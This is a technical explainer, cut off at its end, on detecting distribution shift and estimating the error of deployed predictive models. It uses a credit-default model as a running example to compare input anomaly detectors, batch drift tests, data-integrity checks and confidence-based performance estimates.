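# Anomaly detection and performance self-assessment as safeguards for deployed predictive models

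## How deployed models go wrong and what a monitor can see

A predictive model is a program that uses facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay, how long a patient will wait for a scan, or how late a flight will leave. Developers fit the model to some past cases with known outcomes and count how often it is wrong on the rest. This error rate is the main evidence that the model is good enough to use, but it may no longer hold for the new cases that arrive after deployment. Methods for noticing this are called monitoring. They include anomaly detection, the search for cases or groups of cases that look unlike the earlier ones, and performance self-assessment, the attempt to estimate a model's error rate from its own outputs.

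A test result holds for the population that supplied the test cases. A fixed model's average error depends only on the mix of inputs and outcomes in the cases it receives, so if an unaltered model's error rises by more than chance would explain, that mix has changed. Ordinary testing gives little protection against such a change because developers often pick the test cases at random from the same months and places as the training cases.

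### A loan model and its late labels

A lender might use a model that estimates an applicant's chance of default from income, debts, credit score, job history and the purpose of the loan. The label, meaning the true outcome that the model tried to predict, is whether the borrower defaulted, and it arrives late. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, rank consumers by the chance of serious delinquency in the 24 months after scoring, according to *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter in the examination manual of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer. A lender that defines default over the same window has to wait two years for a complete set of labels on this month's loans. Delays vary widely between fields. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives several days for most card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions.

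Labels also arrive sooner for defaults than for repaid loans. A borrower who stops paying in month four produces a label soon afterwards, while one who keeps paying produces none until the window closes, so the first labels from any month's loans contain too many defaults. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) met a version of this problem in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, which uses real loan data. Their dataset holds only resolved loans, so a recent loan appears only if it resolved early. To limit the bias, they used only the first 24 months of their evaluation period.

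Most monitors compare reference data with production data. Reference data have labels, and the model's operator knows how well the model performs on them. A lender, for example, might use loans from a few years ago whose outcomes are settled. Production data are what the model receives in use, such as this month's loan applications, and usually have no labels at first.

### Four ways for the data to change

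X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is the mix of applicants, P(Y) is the overall default rate, and P(Y|X) is the chance that an applicant with given inputs defaults.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the lender starts advertising to freelancers and their share of applications rises from 5% to 30%, but a freelancer with a given income and debts is as likely to default as before. Whether this shift does harm depends on which applicants the model predicts less accurately. If it is wrong for 10% of salaried applicants and 25% of freelancers, its overall error rises from 10.75% to 14.5%. If it were more accurate for freelancers than for salaried applicants, the same shift would lower the error. A monitor can detect the shift from the inputs alone, but it cannot determine the effect on the error from them.

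Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the typical inputs of each outcome, stays the same. More borrowers default, but the defaulters look like the defaulters of earlier years and the repayers like earlier repayers. This leaves a trace in the inputs, since a pool with more future defaulters contains more of whatever marks defaulters out. The trace is faint where the inputs separate the two groups poorly. Label shift also alters each applicant's risk, in a very regular way. If the default rate moves from π₀ to π₁, Bayes' rule multiplies everybody's odds of default by the same factor:

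[π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

A rise from 15.6% to 23.3% multiplies each applicant's odds by about 1.64. An applicant whose risk was 10% now has a risk of about 15%, and one at 30% is now at about 41%. The applicants' ranking by risk does not change.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same application now carries a different risk. For example, after a large local employer closes, applicants who would have repaid last year default this year. Unlike in label shift, the change need not follow one common factor; risk may rise for renters and fall for owners. If the mix of applicants stays the same, the change is not visible in the inputs or in the outputs the model computes from them. Two loan books can have identical applications and different default rates, and a general proof that unlabelled data do not determine the error rate starts from this possibility.

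The fourth kind of change is a data-integrity fault, a failure in how the lender or its suppliers record or process data that changes the model's inputs although the world has not changed. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found that in 2022 Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, introduced "test code" into a live scoring server and then sold inaccurate scores (*Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). American Banker's *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors* reported that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The FDIC manual describes a more ordinary fault, in which banks did not report credit limits to the bureaus. A scoring model might then use the highest past balance in place of the missing limit, which makes the borrower appear to be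 using more of the available credit and can lower the score.

Faults usually show up in the inputs, but Leest and colleagues point out that a fault and a real change in the population can produce the same shift. They list missing fields, stale snapshots, changed units and failed joins (lookups that should attach one table's records to another's). If a failed join sets income to zero for half of the applicants, the lender's dashboard shows a sudden drop in income. When the labels arrive, people with a recorded income of zero have defaulted far less than such people used to, which looks like concept shift. The lender should repair the join rather than retrain the model. A join that attaches the wrong customer's income to each application is harder to catch, because the income column keeps its usual distribution and only its relation to the other columns changes.

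### What a monitor can flag, and how to judge it

A monitor may flag a single odd case, such as a loan application from a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. The monitor gives the application an anomaly score, a number that measures how unusual an input or output looks, and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. Some odd cases are typing errors, while others are out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, such as a business loan application sent to a model for personal loans.

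Checking cases one at a time can miss a change in their mix, because each case may be ordinary. A single application from a freelancer isn't unusual, so a sixfold rise in freelancers' share of applications shows up only across a batch. In finance, the usual measure of how far the mix has moved between two batches is the population stability index. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* gives 0.2 as the typical threshold for a significant shift.

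The lender's main concern is a rise in the error rate, which it needs labels to measure directly. The error rate can rise without any odd cases or change in the stream, as in concept shift, or stay flat even when the alarms for both go off.

To judge the monitor itself one has to say which changes it ought to catch. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) starts from nominal conditions, under which the model is known to perform satisfactorily, and calls a shift harmful if it degrades performance excessively. The lender might set its tolerance at two percentage points above the tested error. The freelancer example, at 3.75 points, is then a harmful shift, and a change that adds half a point is not. With the tolerance fixed, three measures follow:

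- The false-alarm rate is how often the monitor warns when nothing harmful has happened.
- The detection rate is how often it warns when a harmful shift has happened.
- The detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the harmful shift and the warning.

A warning about a real but harmless change therefore counts as a false alarm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier methods for detecting shift in unlabelled data because they raise such alarms.

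### A model can rank well and still give the wrong probabilities

The loan model can rank applicants well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random repayer. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer, and calibration is how well that confidence matches how often the answer is right. If the loan model is well calibrated, 80% of the applicants it gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay.

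Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found that calibration worsened on later loans while ranking held up. They trained three kinds of model on 2013 loans from LendingClub, a US online lending platform, and tested them on 2016 loans. The default rate was 15.6% in the first group and 23.3% in the second. AUROC, which measures ranking, was between 0.62 and 0.66 on the 2016 loans, mediocre but slightly higher than on held-back 2013 loans. However, the average gap between predicted and observed default rates, across ten groups of borrowers, was 7 to 8 percentage points. When they shifted every prediction by one constant on the log-odds scale, so that the mean prediction matched the 2016 default rate, the gap fell to between 0.5 and 2.9 points.

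That is the pattern one would expect from label shift, since multiplying everybody's odds by one factor is the same as adding a constant to the log-odds. A lender that funds the best-ranked half of its applicants would have noticed little. A lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities would have charged too little on average. (The correction used the 2016 outcomes, so nobody could have applied it when the loans went out.)

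Shoeibi and colleagues nonetheless decline to name the cause. The dataset again contains only resolved loans, and it lacks both the loan term and the date the outcomes were recorded. The higher default rate may reflect worse borrowers, the absence of 2016 loans that were still in repayment, or both. A modest concept shift could also be present. When they simulated one by changing labels according to a rule, their tests responded clearly for only one of the three kinds of model, and only at the strongest setting, which changed 9.2% of the labels. Even when every outcome is known, it can be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred.

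### How much models decay with age

The much-repeated figure that 91% of models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, next-day closing prices of 11 stocks, patient delays at four hospital facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They fitted four standard types of model to each dataset (penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network), which makes 128 pairs. All of these models predict a number, whereas the loan model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Because they wanted to study decay that would happen without any obvious warning to the user, they required good accuracy at the start and chose data without abrupt changes in the target.

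The experiment imitates deployment many times over. Each run trains a model on the year of data before a random date t₀ and tests it dT days later. The measure is relative error,

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 1 means that the model is as good as when it was new. At a value of 2 the squared error has doubled, so the typical miss is about 41% larger.

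Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the pairs, but they give no numerical cut-off for it. Instead, they plot E_rel against age and describe the curves. Some climb gradually, some stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply, and in others the median holds while the spread between good and bad runs widens. The paper uses a limit of 2 only in a separate calculation of how long models stay accurate on two sample datasets. The 91% is therefore the share of pairs that got worse with age by some unspecified amount, not a failure rate. The sample is also lopsided, with 26 of the 32 datasets from airports and the stock market. Share prices are an awkward test because a random forest averages outcomes from its training data and cannot predict a price above the highest one there, so a steady rise in a share's price is enough to make its predictions inaccurate.

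They also argue that drift in the data cannot by itself explain the decay. Their best evidence is a neural network and a linear model that had the same training and test data. The neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while the linear model stayed accurate. This shows that the damage from a shift depends heavily on the choice of model, not just on the size of the shift. It cannot show that a fixed model gets worse on an unchanged mix of cases, because that is impossible except by chance.

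Not all models decay, either. *Drift Happens* (2026) measures how the accuracy of neural networks changes with the time between the end of training and the test period. In its tables, a large vision transformer fell from 91.0% to 70.7% on later data, and a large convolutional network rose from 85.9% to 91.4%. In lending, the loss is modest. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained a model on loans from before 2010 and tested it, without updates, on each year from 2010 to 2018. Its mean AUROC was 0.608, against 0.661 for a model retrained every year on the previous three years. Some of that gap may come from thin early data, since the records begin in June 2007. Recalibrating the original model every year improved its probabilities but left its mean AUROC at 0.608.

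### What should a safeguard rely on?

The lender has the inputs immediately but gets the outcomes two years late, and must decide in between whether to keep trusting the model. People disagree about which evidence to base that decision on. Some would flag any inputs that look unlike the reference data, because the model has no record of success there. Others would use the model's own confidence, suitably corrected, to estimate how often it is wrong. A third group trusts only real outcomes, and puts its effort into getting labels sooner and testing them properly. A fourth would have the developer state in advance the model's range of validity, which is the set of conditions under which users can expect its tested performance to hold, and would not allow anyone to use the model outside that range.

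## First view: watch the inputs for anything unfamiliar

In the first view, the safeguard monitors the model's inputs, which the lender has on the day an application arrives. A monitor based on defaults would need months to detect a problem. If a failed join sets half of the applicants' incomes to zero on Monday night, an input monitor can stop the model on Tuesday, before many bad scores have turned into loans.

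Supporters also have an argument about evidence. The tested error rate contains no information about kinds of case that the reference data lack, such as business loans. The model may turn out to do well on them, but nobody has checked. On this view an unfamiliar input is reason enough to stop and look, and the lender needn't first show that the answer is wrong. (Critics such as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that the usual detectors do not really measure whether an input is foreign.)

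### Scores for a single input

Most methods for single inputs come from research on image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. For each class c the network computes a number f_c(x), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the model assigns to any class, and it serves as the model's confidence. A monitor flags inputs with low confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small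 photographs in ten classes, and mixed its test pictures with photographs of scenes. The AUROC was 95%, meaning that a random CIFAR-10 picture got higher confidence than a random scene 95% of the time. The AUROC was only 61% for a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and then given blog posts.

They also fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, and its average confidence on the noise was 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits usually got even higher confidence. The confidence score is therefore useful for ranking inputs, but its absolute value means little, and the threshold for flagging an input has to be chosen using data.

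Softmax also discards information. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 9, 1 and 0 give the first class 99.95%, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4. The energy score keeps the difference:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The energy is about −9 in the first case and −5 in the second, and a higher energy counts as more unusual. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) explains why this should work. Training raises the logit of the correct class on the training cases, which lowers their energy. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so these differences partly cancel in the softmax score. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number got confidences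 of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies the energy score to images of plant diseases, both with a finished classifier and with one retrained to widen the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The energy score does not transfer to every loan model. Many yes-or-no models compute a single logit f for default, which is equivalent to fixing the other logit at zero. The energy is then −log(1 + exp(f)), which depends only on the predicted risk, so a monitor using it would flag the safest applicants instead of the most unfamiliar ones.

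### Distance from the familiar cases

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, look one step earlier, at the features z(x), the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. They run the training cases through the network and record the average features μ_c of each class. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how the features vary together around those averages. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

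D²(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

Two features are enough to see what Σ does. Suppose they are income and debt, in standard deviations, and that the two have a correlation of 0.8 because people who earn more usually borrow more. If an applicant differs from a class average by a in income and b in debt, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

Let the average repayer be at (0, 0) and the average defaulter at (−0.5, 0.5). Applicant A has high income and high debt, while applicant B has low income and high debt.

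| Applicant | Income, debt | D² to repayers | D² to defaulters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| B | −1.5, 1.5 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

B is closer than A to both averages in straight-line distance. But A fits the usual pattern of income and debt while B does not, and the Mahalanobis distance accounts for this.

To set the threshold, the lender scores reference loans that it did not use for fitting, say 10,000 of them, and sorts the scores. The 9,500th smallest becomes the threshold, so 95% of these loans pass. If the threshold is 5.2, A passes and B gets a flag. The same method works for the other scores, with the direction reversed where a low value is suspicious. This sets the false alarm rate, so a lender with 4,000 ordinary applications a month will flag about 200 of them, but how many foreign inputs the monitor catches depends on what those inputs look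 like.

Benchmark results from those years often showed large improvements. With the threshold set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures passed, Lee and colleagues caught 32% of house-number pictures with the softmax score, 55% with the plain Mahalanobis score and 96% after two refinements. They shifted each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it, and they combined distances from several layers of the network. At the same setting, Liu and colleagues missed 51% of unfamiliar pictures with softmax and 33% with energy, averaged over six collections. They cut the miss rate to 3.3% by retraining the network with a huge set of unrelated pictures as examples of unfamiliar inputs.

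These are past results on particular datasets, and a lender shouldn't expect the same catch rates, because house numbers differ from photographs of animals far more than one year's loan applications differ from the next year's. The gains also didn't carry over reliably to later tests. Li and colleagues observe that simple scores such as maximum softmax probability still tend to match the best methods, even on more sophisticated benchmarks.

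Density models do not use a classifier. They estimate the probability density p(x) of the reference inputs and use −log p(x) as the anomaly score, so improbable inputs score high. However, researchers found that deep generative models, the neural networks that learn such densities for images, sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute this to the models' sensitivity to low-level image statistics.

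Density also has a simpler problem when the inputs have many columns. With 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where all 100 are zero, yet almost every real case lies about 10 units from that point. Many lenders use software that fills in missing fields with the column average. An application with every field missing would then be exactly at the peak, and the density model would score it as the most ordinary application of all. The Mahalanobis distance has much the same problem.

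Jaziri and colleagues object that all these methods reduce an input to one number. They prove that, for any such score, two different kinds of shift can produce exactly the same distribution of scores under mild conditions. In their experiments, several detectors separated familiar from foreign images well, but the scores of the different foreign collections overlapped heavily. A lender likewise can't tell from a high score whether to repair a join, turn away a business loan or retrain the model. Jaziri and colleagues instead record several statistics while a generative model removes noise from the input step by step. They report that this both detects a shift and identifies its type, in images and in tables of data.

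### When detection is possible at all

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study what conditions the familiar and foreign sources must meet for any detection method to succeed. Their learner sees only familiar inputs and must then sort a mixture of both. If the same input can come from either source, no rule can sort the mixture perfectly. A freelancer's application looks the same before and after the lender starts advertising to freelancers, so no score computed on one application at a time could detect that shift.

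In 2022, Fang and colleagues showed that, for rules of limited complexity, having two sources that never produce the same input does not guarantee success with a number of training cases fixed in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri later proved that it does not guarantee success even if the learner may use any rule and any number of cases. A finite sample always leaves gaps between its points, and the learner cannot tell from the sample whether familiar or foreign inputs will appear in a gap.

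The learner needs a further assumption to decide whether inputs in the gaps are familiar or foreign. The simplest is a minimum distance τ between the two sources. A learner that knows τ can accept every input within τ of a training case and reject everything else. It then accepts no foreign inputs, and it wrongly rejects familiar ones less often as training cases accumulate. It is also enough to assume that one of the two sources has a smooth density, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change. Under either assumption, the learner can determine in advance how many training cases it needs only if there is also a limit on how far apart familiar inputs can be. Assuming that the familiar region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, helps less. With two or more features, convexity is not enough on its own, but it is enough for eventual success if the familiar inputs also have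 a density.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks happen to have such helpful properties. However, the lender cannot verify these properties from its reference data, because the distance τ concerns inputs the lender hasn't seen yet. Such a distance is plausible for business loans sent to the wrong model, but not for a fraudster who copies an ordinary applicant's details.

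### Tests on a batch of inputs

To find a change in the mix of applications, a monitor has to compare whole batches. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one numerical column at a time. Let F(v) be the share of applicants with a value of v or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two batches at any v:

Z = max_v |F_ref(v) − F_prod(v)|

Suppose 40% of reference applicants and 52% of this month's applicants earn $50,000 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other income. Then Z is 0.12. With 1,000 applications in each batch, chance would produce a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so the lender would conclude that incomes have shifted. A lender that tests 20 columns this way should expect about one false alarm per batch. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% among the columns, so a column raises an alarm only if chance would produce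 its result no more than 0.25% of the time.

To compute the population stability index, the lender sorts the cases into bins, takes each bin's share p in the reference data and q in production, and adds up (q − p) ln(q/p). Here is the freelancer example again, with the salaried applicants split in two:

| Employment | Reference p | Production q | (q − p) ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 75% | 55% | 0.062 |
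| Temporary | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Freelance | 5% | 30% | 0.448 |

The index is 0.52, well above the usual threshold of 0.2, and most of it comes from the freelancers. It is easy to compute and explain, but the logarithm is undefined if a bin is empty in one batch, and the index can be large by chance in small batches.

Both measures look at columns separately, so they miss a join that attaches the wrong customer's income to each application. Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole rows. It uses a similarity function k, close to 1 for two nearly identical rows and close to 0 for very different ones, and computes

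MMD² = average k within reference + average k within production − 2 × average k across the two.

If those averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.52, the result is 0.14. To judge whether that is large, the lender pools all the rows, randomly splits them into two new batches and recomputes the figure, perhaps a thousand times. If hardly any of the random splits reach 0.14, the original batches differ. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rows.

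Another way to compare whole rows is to train a second classifier to tell reference rows from production rows. The lender trains it on half of the data and tests it on the other half. If the two batches come from the same source, the classifier can do no better than a coin. An accuracy of 56% on 1,000 held-out rows would be nearly four standard deviations above chance. Provided that it can combine columns, such a classifier can also find the scrambled incomes. It has the further advantage of ranking the rows by how typical they are of the new batch, which gives an analyst somewhere to start. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test halves researchers had assumed to be alike. Their tests flagged a difference, and many of the most unusual digits turned out to be sixes written at a slightly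 different slant. (The difference did no harm to the classifier.)

The last option is to test the model's outputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed black-box shift detection for label shift. Suppose the loan model classes 60% of future defaulters and 20% of future repayers as "high risk". If the default rate is π, the share of applicants in that class is

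0.6π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.4π.

At a default rate of 15.6%, this gives a high-risk share of 26.2%. If the share rises to 29.3%, the equation gives a new default rate of about 23.3%, two years before the labels are complete. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) sets out the general equation for any number of classes and applies it to data that arrive period by period. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, as long as the model puts different proportions of defaulters and repayers in the high-risk class. If it put 30% of both groups there, the share would stay at 30% regardless of the default rate. The estimate also depends on the label-shift assumption, because an influx of freelancers could raise the high-risk share too, and the equation would then give a wrong default rate.

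When used only to detect that a shift has occurred, the test worked on more kinds of shift than its theory covers. Rabanser and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with simulated changes such as added noise, rotated images and missing classes. The best method overall applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of the classifier's output probabilities. With 1,000 production images, it detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 54% for tests on the raw pixels, 51% for the classifier that tells the batches apart, and at most 61% for maximum mean discrepancy. One likely reason is that the classifier's outputs reduce thousands of pixels to ten numbers that matter for its task. But as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, many different inputs lead to the same output, so some shifts don't show up in the outputs.

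### Checks for broken data

None of this is necessary to notice that a column is empty. Data-integrity checks compare the inputs with simple rules about what the data should look like. For the loan model they might include these:

- Missing values: the share of blank or zero incomes is no higher than usual.
- Impossible values: nobody has negative debts, and no 19-year-old has thirty years of employment.
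- Stale tables: the newest record from the credit bureau is at most a few days old.
- Format and volume: amounts arrive in dollars and not in cents, and the number of applications is plausible for a weekday.

Simple checks on the input columns are often the easiest useful alarms to set up. Each one is a count or a comparison that a programmer can write in an afternoon and run on every batch, and a failure shows which column is at fault. If a third of incomes are suddenly zero, an analyst will look at the data join first, whereas with a stability index of 0.52 for income, the analyst still has to find out whether the applicants or the software changed.

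A simple check can also be more sensitive than a statistical test. Suppose 1 in 1,000 applications normally has an income of zero, and a partial fault raises this to 20 in 1,000. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would be only about 0.02, well under the 0.06 needed for significance at that sample size. Counting the zeros would show a twentyfold increase.

However, the rules cover only faults that somebody has thought of. The wrong Equifax scores described earlier would probably have passed, because a credit score that is 25 points too low is still a valid score. A stale table can also pass every check on its values, so its date needs a separate check.

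### What monitoring systems actually use

The most elaborate methods are rare in working monitors. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies from 2009 to early 2025. Of these, 100 are formal publications, and the other 36 are "gray" literature such as preprints, company websites and the documentation of monitoring tools. These are the numbers of studies they list for some of the measures:

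| Measure | Formal | Gray |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 11 | 8 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 5 | 7 |
| Population stability index | 3 | 6 |
| Share of missing values | 5 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis distance, for anomalies | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0 | 1 |
| Age of input tables | 1 | 0 |

The stability index is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. The review finds that learned detectors are used more often than fixed distances to flag single odd inputs. It groups these detectors under broad headings such as "machine learning", so it gives no separate count for classifiers that tell two batches apart.

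The counts are only a rough guide to practice, because a study that describes a tool may not show how many companies use it. Naveed and colleagues also left out papers that only present a new method for detecting drift or foreign inputs, so the table understates how much research exists on the rarer methods. That choice makes the table more informative about complete monitoring systems, where the preference for simple tests on single columns is clear. The low count for checks on the age of input tables is harder to defend, since such a check takes almost no effort and catches a fault that the distribution tests can miss.

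Input tests have not replaced labels in these systems either. Nearly half of the studies describe monitoring that needs no labels, but 28 studies use accuracy measured against real outcomes, more than the 19 that use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

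## Second view: estimate the error rate from the model's own outputs

In the second view, a safeguard should estimate the model's current error rate, because that is the number its users have to act on. The lender can see from a stability index of 0.52 that its applicants have changed a lot, but not whether the model's error has risen from 10.75% to 14.5%, as in the freelancer example, or has fallen. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) argue in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that drift measures in general have this problem. Their units do not correspond to any measure of performance, so a drift score gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A lender with an estimated error rate can compare it directly with its tolerance of two percentage points.

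Supporters also worry about acting on drift alone. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that a team will sometimes retrain a model that was working well if it treats every shift in the inputs as a loss of performance.

Most classifiers produce a probability with each answer, so the lender already has it on the day the application arrives. Some methods work from these probabilities, and others compare the model's answers with those of similar models. All of them estimate the error rate of a whole batch, unlike abstention, in which the system withholds individual answers that look doubtful.

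### Average confidence

The simplest method takes the mean of the model's confidences as its estimated accuracy. If sᵢ is the confidence of answer i in a batch of n, then

estimated accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Suppose the loan model answers 1,000 applications, 600 of them with 95% confidence, 300 with 80% and 100 with 60%. Its average confidence is 87%. A few months later the split is 400, 350 and 250, and the average has dropped to 81%. The lender would conclude that the error rate has risen from 13% to 19%.

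Estimating accuracy from average confidence works if the model is calibrated on the production data, not just on the reference data. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that the estimate is then unbiased (right on average over many batches) and consistent (it approaches the true accuracy as the batch grows). The method also extends beyond yes-or-no models. For example, a developer can count a flight-delay prediction as correct if it is within 15 minutes of the actual delay, and train a second model to estimate the confidence in each prediction.

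However, models usually lose calibration when the data shift. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, trained three image networks, calibrated them on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with added fog, blur and similar damage. The estimate from average confidence was off by an average of 9.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 points on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes. When the damage was severe, the estimate was often too optimistic. Yet it ranked the damaged CIFAR-10 collections from easy to hard almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Average confidence can therefore be a good sign that the error is rising and still a poor estimate of its size, which is a problem for this view because its main advantage is supposed to be a numerical estimate.

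Researchers have disagreed about whether calibrating the model on reference data first helps. According to Kivimäki and colleagues, Guillory and colleagues found in 2021 that this made average confidence less accurate, while a later group found that it nearly always helped. In Kivimäki and colleagues' own experiments, the error of the estimate often rose in proportion to the calibration error on the shifted data, which suggests that calibrating on reference data helps only to the extent that the calibration carries over to the new data. Using synthetic data to control the shift exactly, they found that average confidence often beat more elaborate methods, though the best method varied a great deal from case to case.

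They also criticise how researchers test the more elaborate methods. The usual test set has thousands or tens of thousands of cases, but a monitor often has to work from a batch of a few hundred, where a method that is accurate on the larger set can give very noisy estimates.

### Counting the cases below a threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates the error rate by counting predictions below a confidence threshold instead of treating the confidences as accurate probabilities. The lender starts with 1,000 reference loans, of which the model got 90% right. It sets the threshold so that 100 of these loans fall below it, the same number the model got wrong. This threshold might be 0.62. If 180 of 1,000 production applications then have a confidence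 below 0.62, ATC estimates an error rate of 18%.

The 100 loans below the threshold need not be the ones that the model got wrong, because ATC only matches the totals. This makes ATC robust to some kinds of poor calibration. If a model is right 90% of the time but has an average confidence of 97%, average confidence overstates its accuracy by seven percentage points even on reference data. ATC gets the reference accuracy right because its threshold is set so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on that data.

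ATC assumes that the same threshold would still match the error count on production data, but this can fail. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applications drop from 95% to 70% confidence. None of them crosses the threshold of 0.62, so the ATC estimate stays at 90%, while average confidence falls by five points. If the model is well calibrated, accuracy has also fallen by five points, and the ATC estimate doesn't reflect it.

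Garg and colleagues report that ATC estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods across a range of image and text datasets. They also offer a version that uses the entropy of all the class probabilities instead of the highest probability. The choice makes no difference for a yes-or-no model, because both scores rank the cases in the same order. They prove that no method can work everywhere without assumptions about the shift, and they do not claim that ATC does.

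### Estimating measures other than accuracy

Accuracy is often a poor measure for a lender. If 15% of borrowers default, a program that predicts repayment for everyone is right 85% of the time but identifies no defaulters. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) uses calibrated probabilities to estimate how many predictions of default and of repayment are right and wrong, and the lender can compute other measures from these counts.

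Take four applicants with calibrated default probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and let the model predict default above 0.5.

| Chance of default | Model's answer | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | default | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | default | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | default | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | repay | 0.7 |

The expected accuracy is the average of the last column, 75%. For accuracy, CBPE is therefore the same as average confidence with calibrated probabilities. But the table also gives an expected 2.3 actual defaulters among the three applicants the model marked as defaulters, and 0.3 among the rest. The lender can expect about 77% of the predicted defaulters to default (2.3 out of 3), and the model to have marked about 88% of all defaulters (2.3 out of 2.6).

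CBPE also gives a range around each estimate. If the four answers are right or wrong independently, there is a 30% chance that all four are right, a 44% chance that three are, and a 26% chance that two or fewer are. With 2,000 applicants in the same proportions, the accuracy would fall between about 73.2% and 76.8% in 95% of cases. This range accounts only for chance variation in the outcomes. If the probabilities are wrong, the true accuracy can be far outside the range, and the calculation will not show it.

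This method also assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated on the production data, which was not true for the LendingClub loans described earlier. Those probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points, so for a model that predicts repayment for nearly everyone, the estimated error rate would have been too low by about the same amount.

### Importance weighting and PAPE

One way to handle covariate shift is to make the reference data resemble the production data. Importance weighting gives each reference case a weight,

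w(x) = p_prod(x) / p_ref(x),

which is how much more common such inputs are in production than in the reference data. The weighted error rate on the reference cases then estimates the production error rate.

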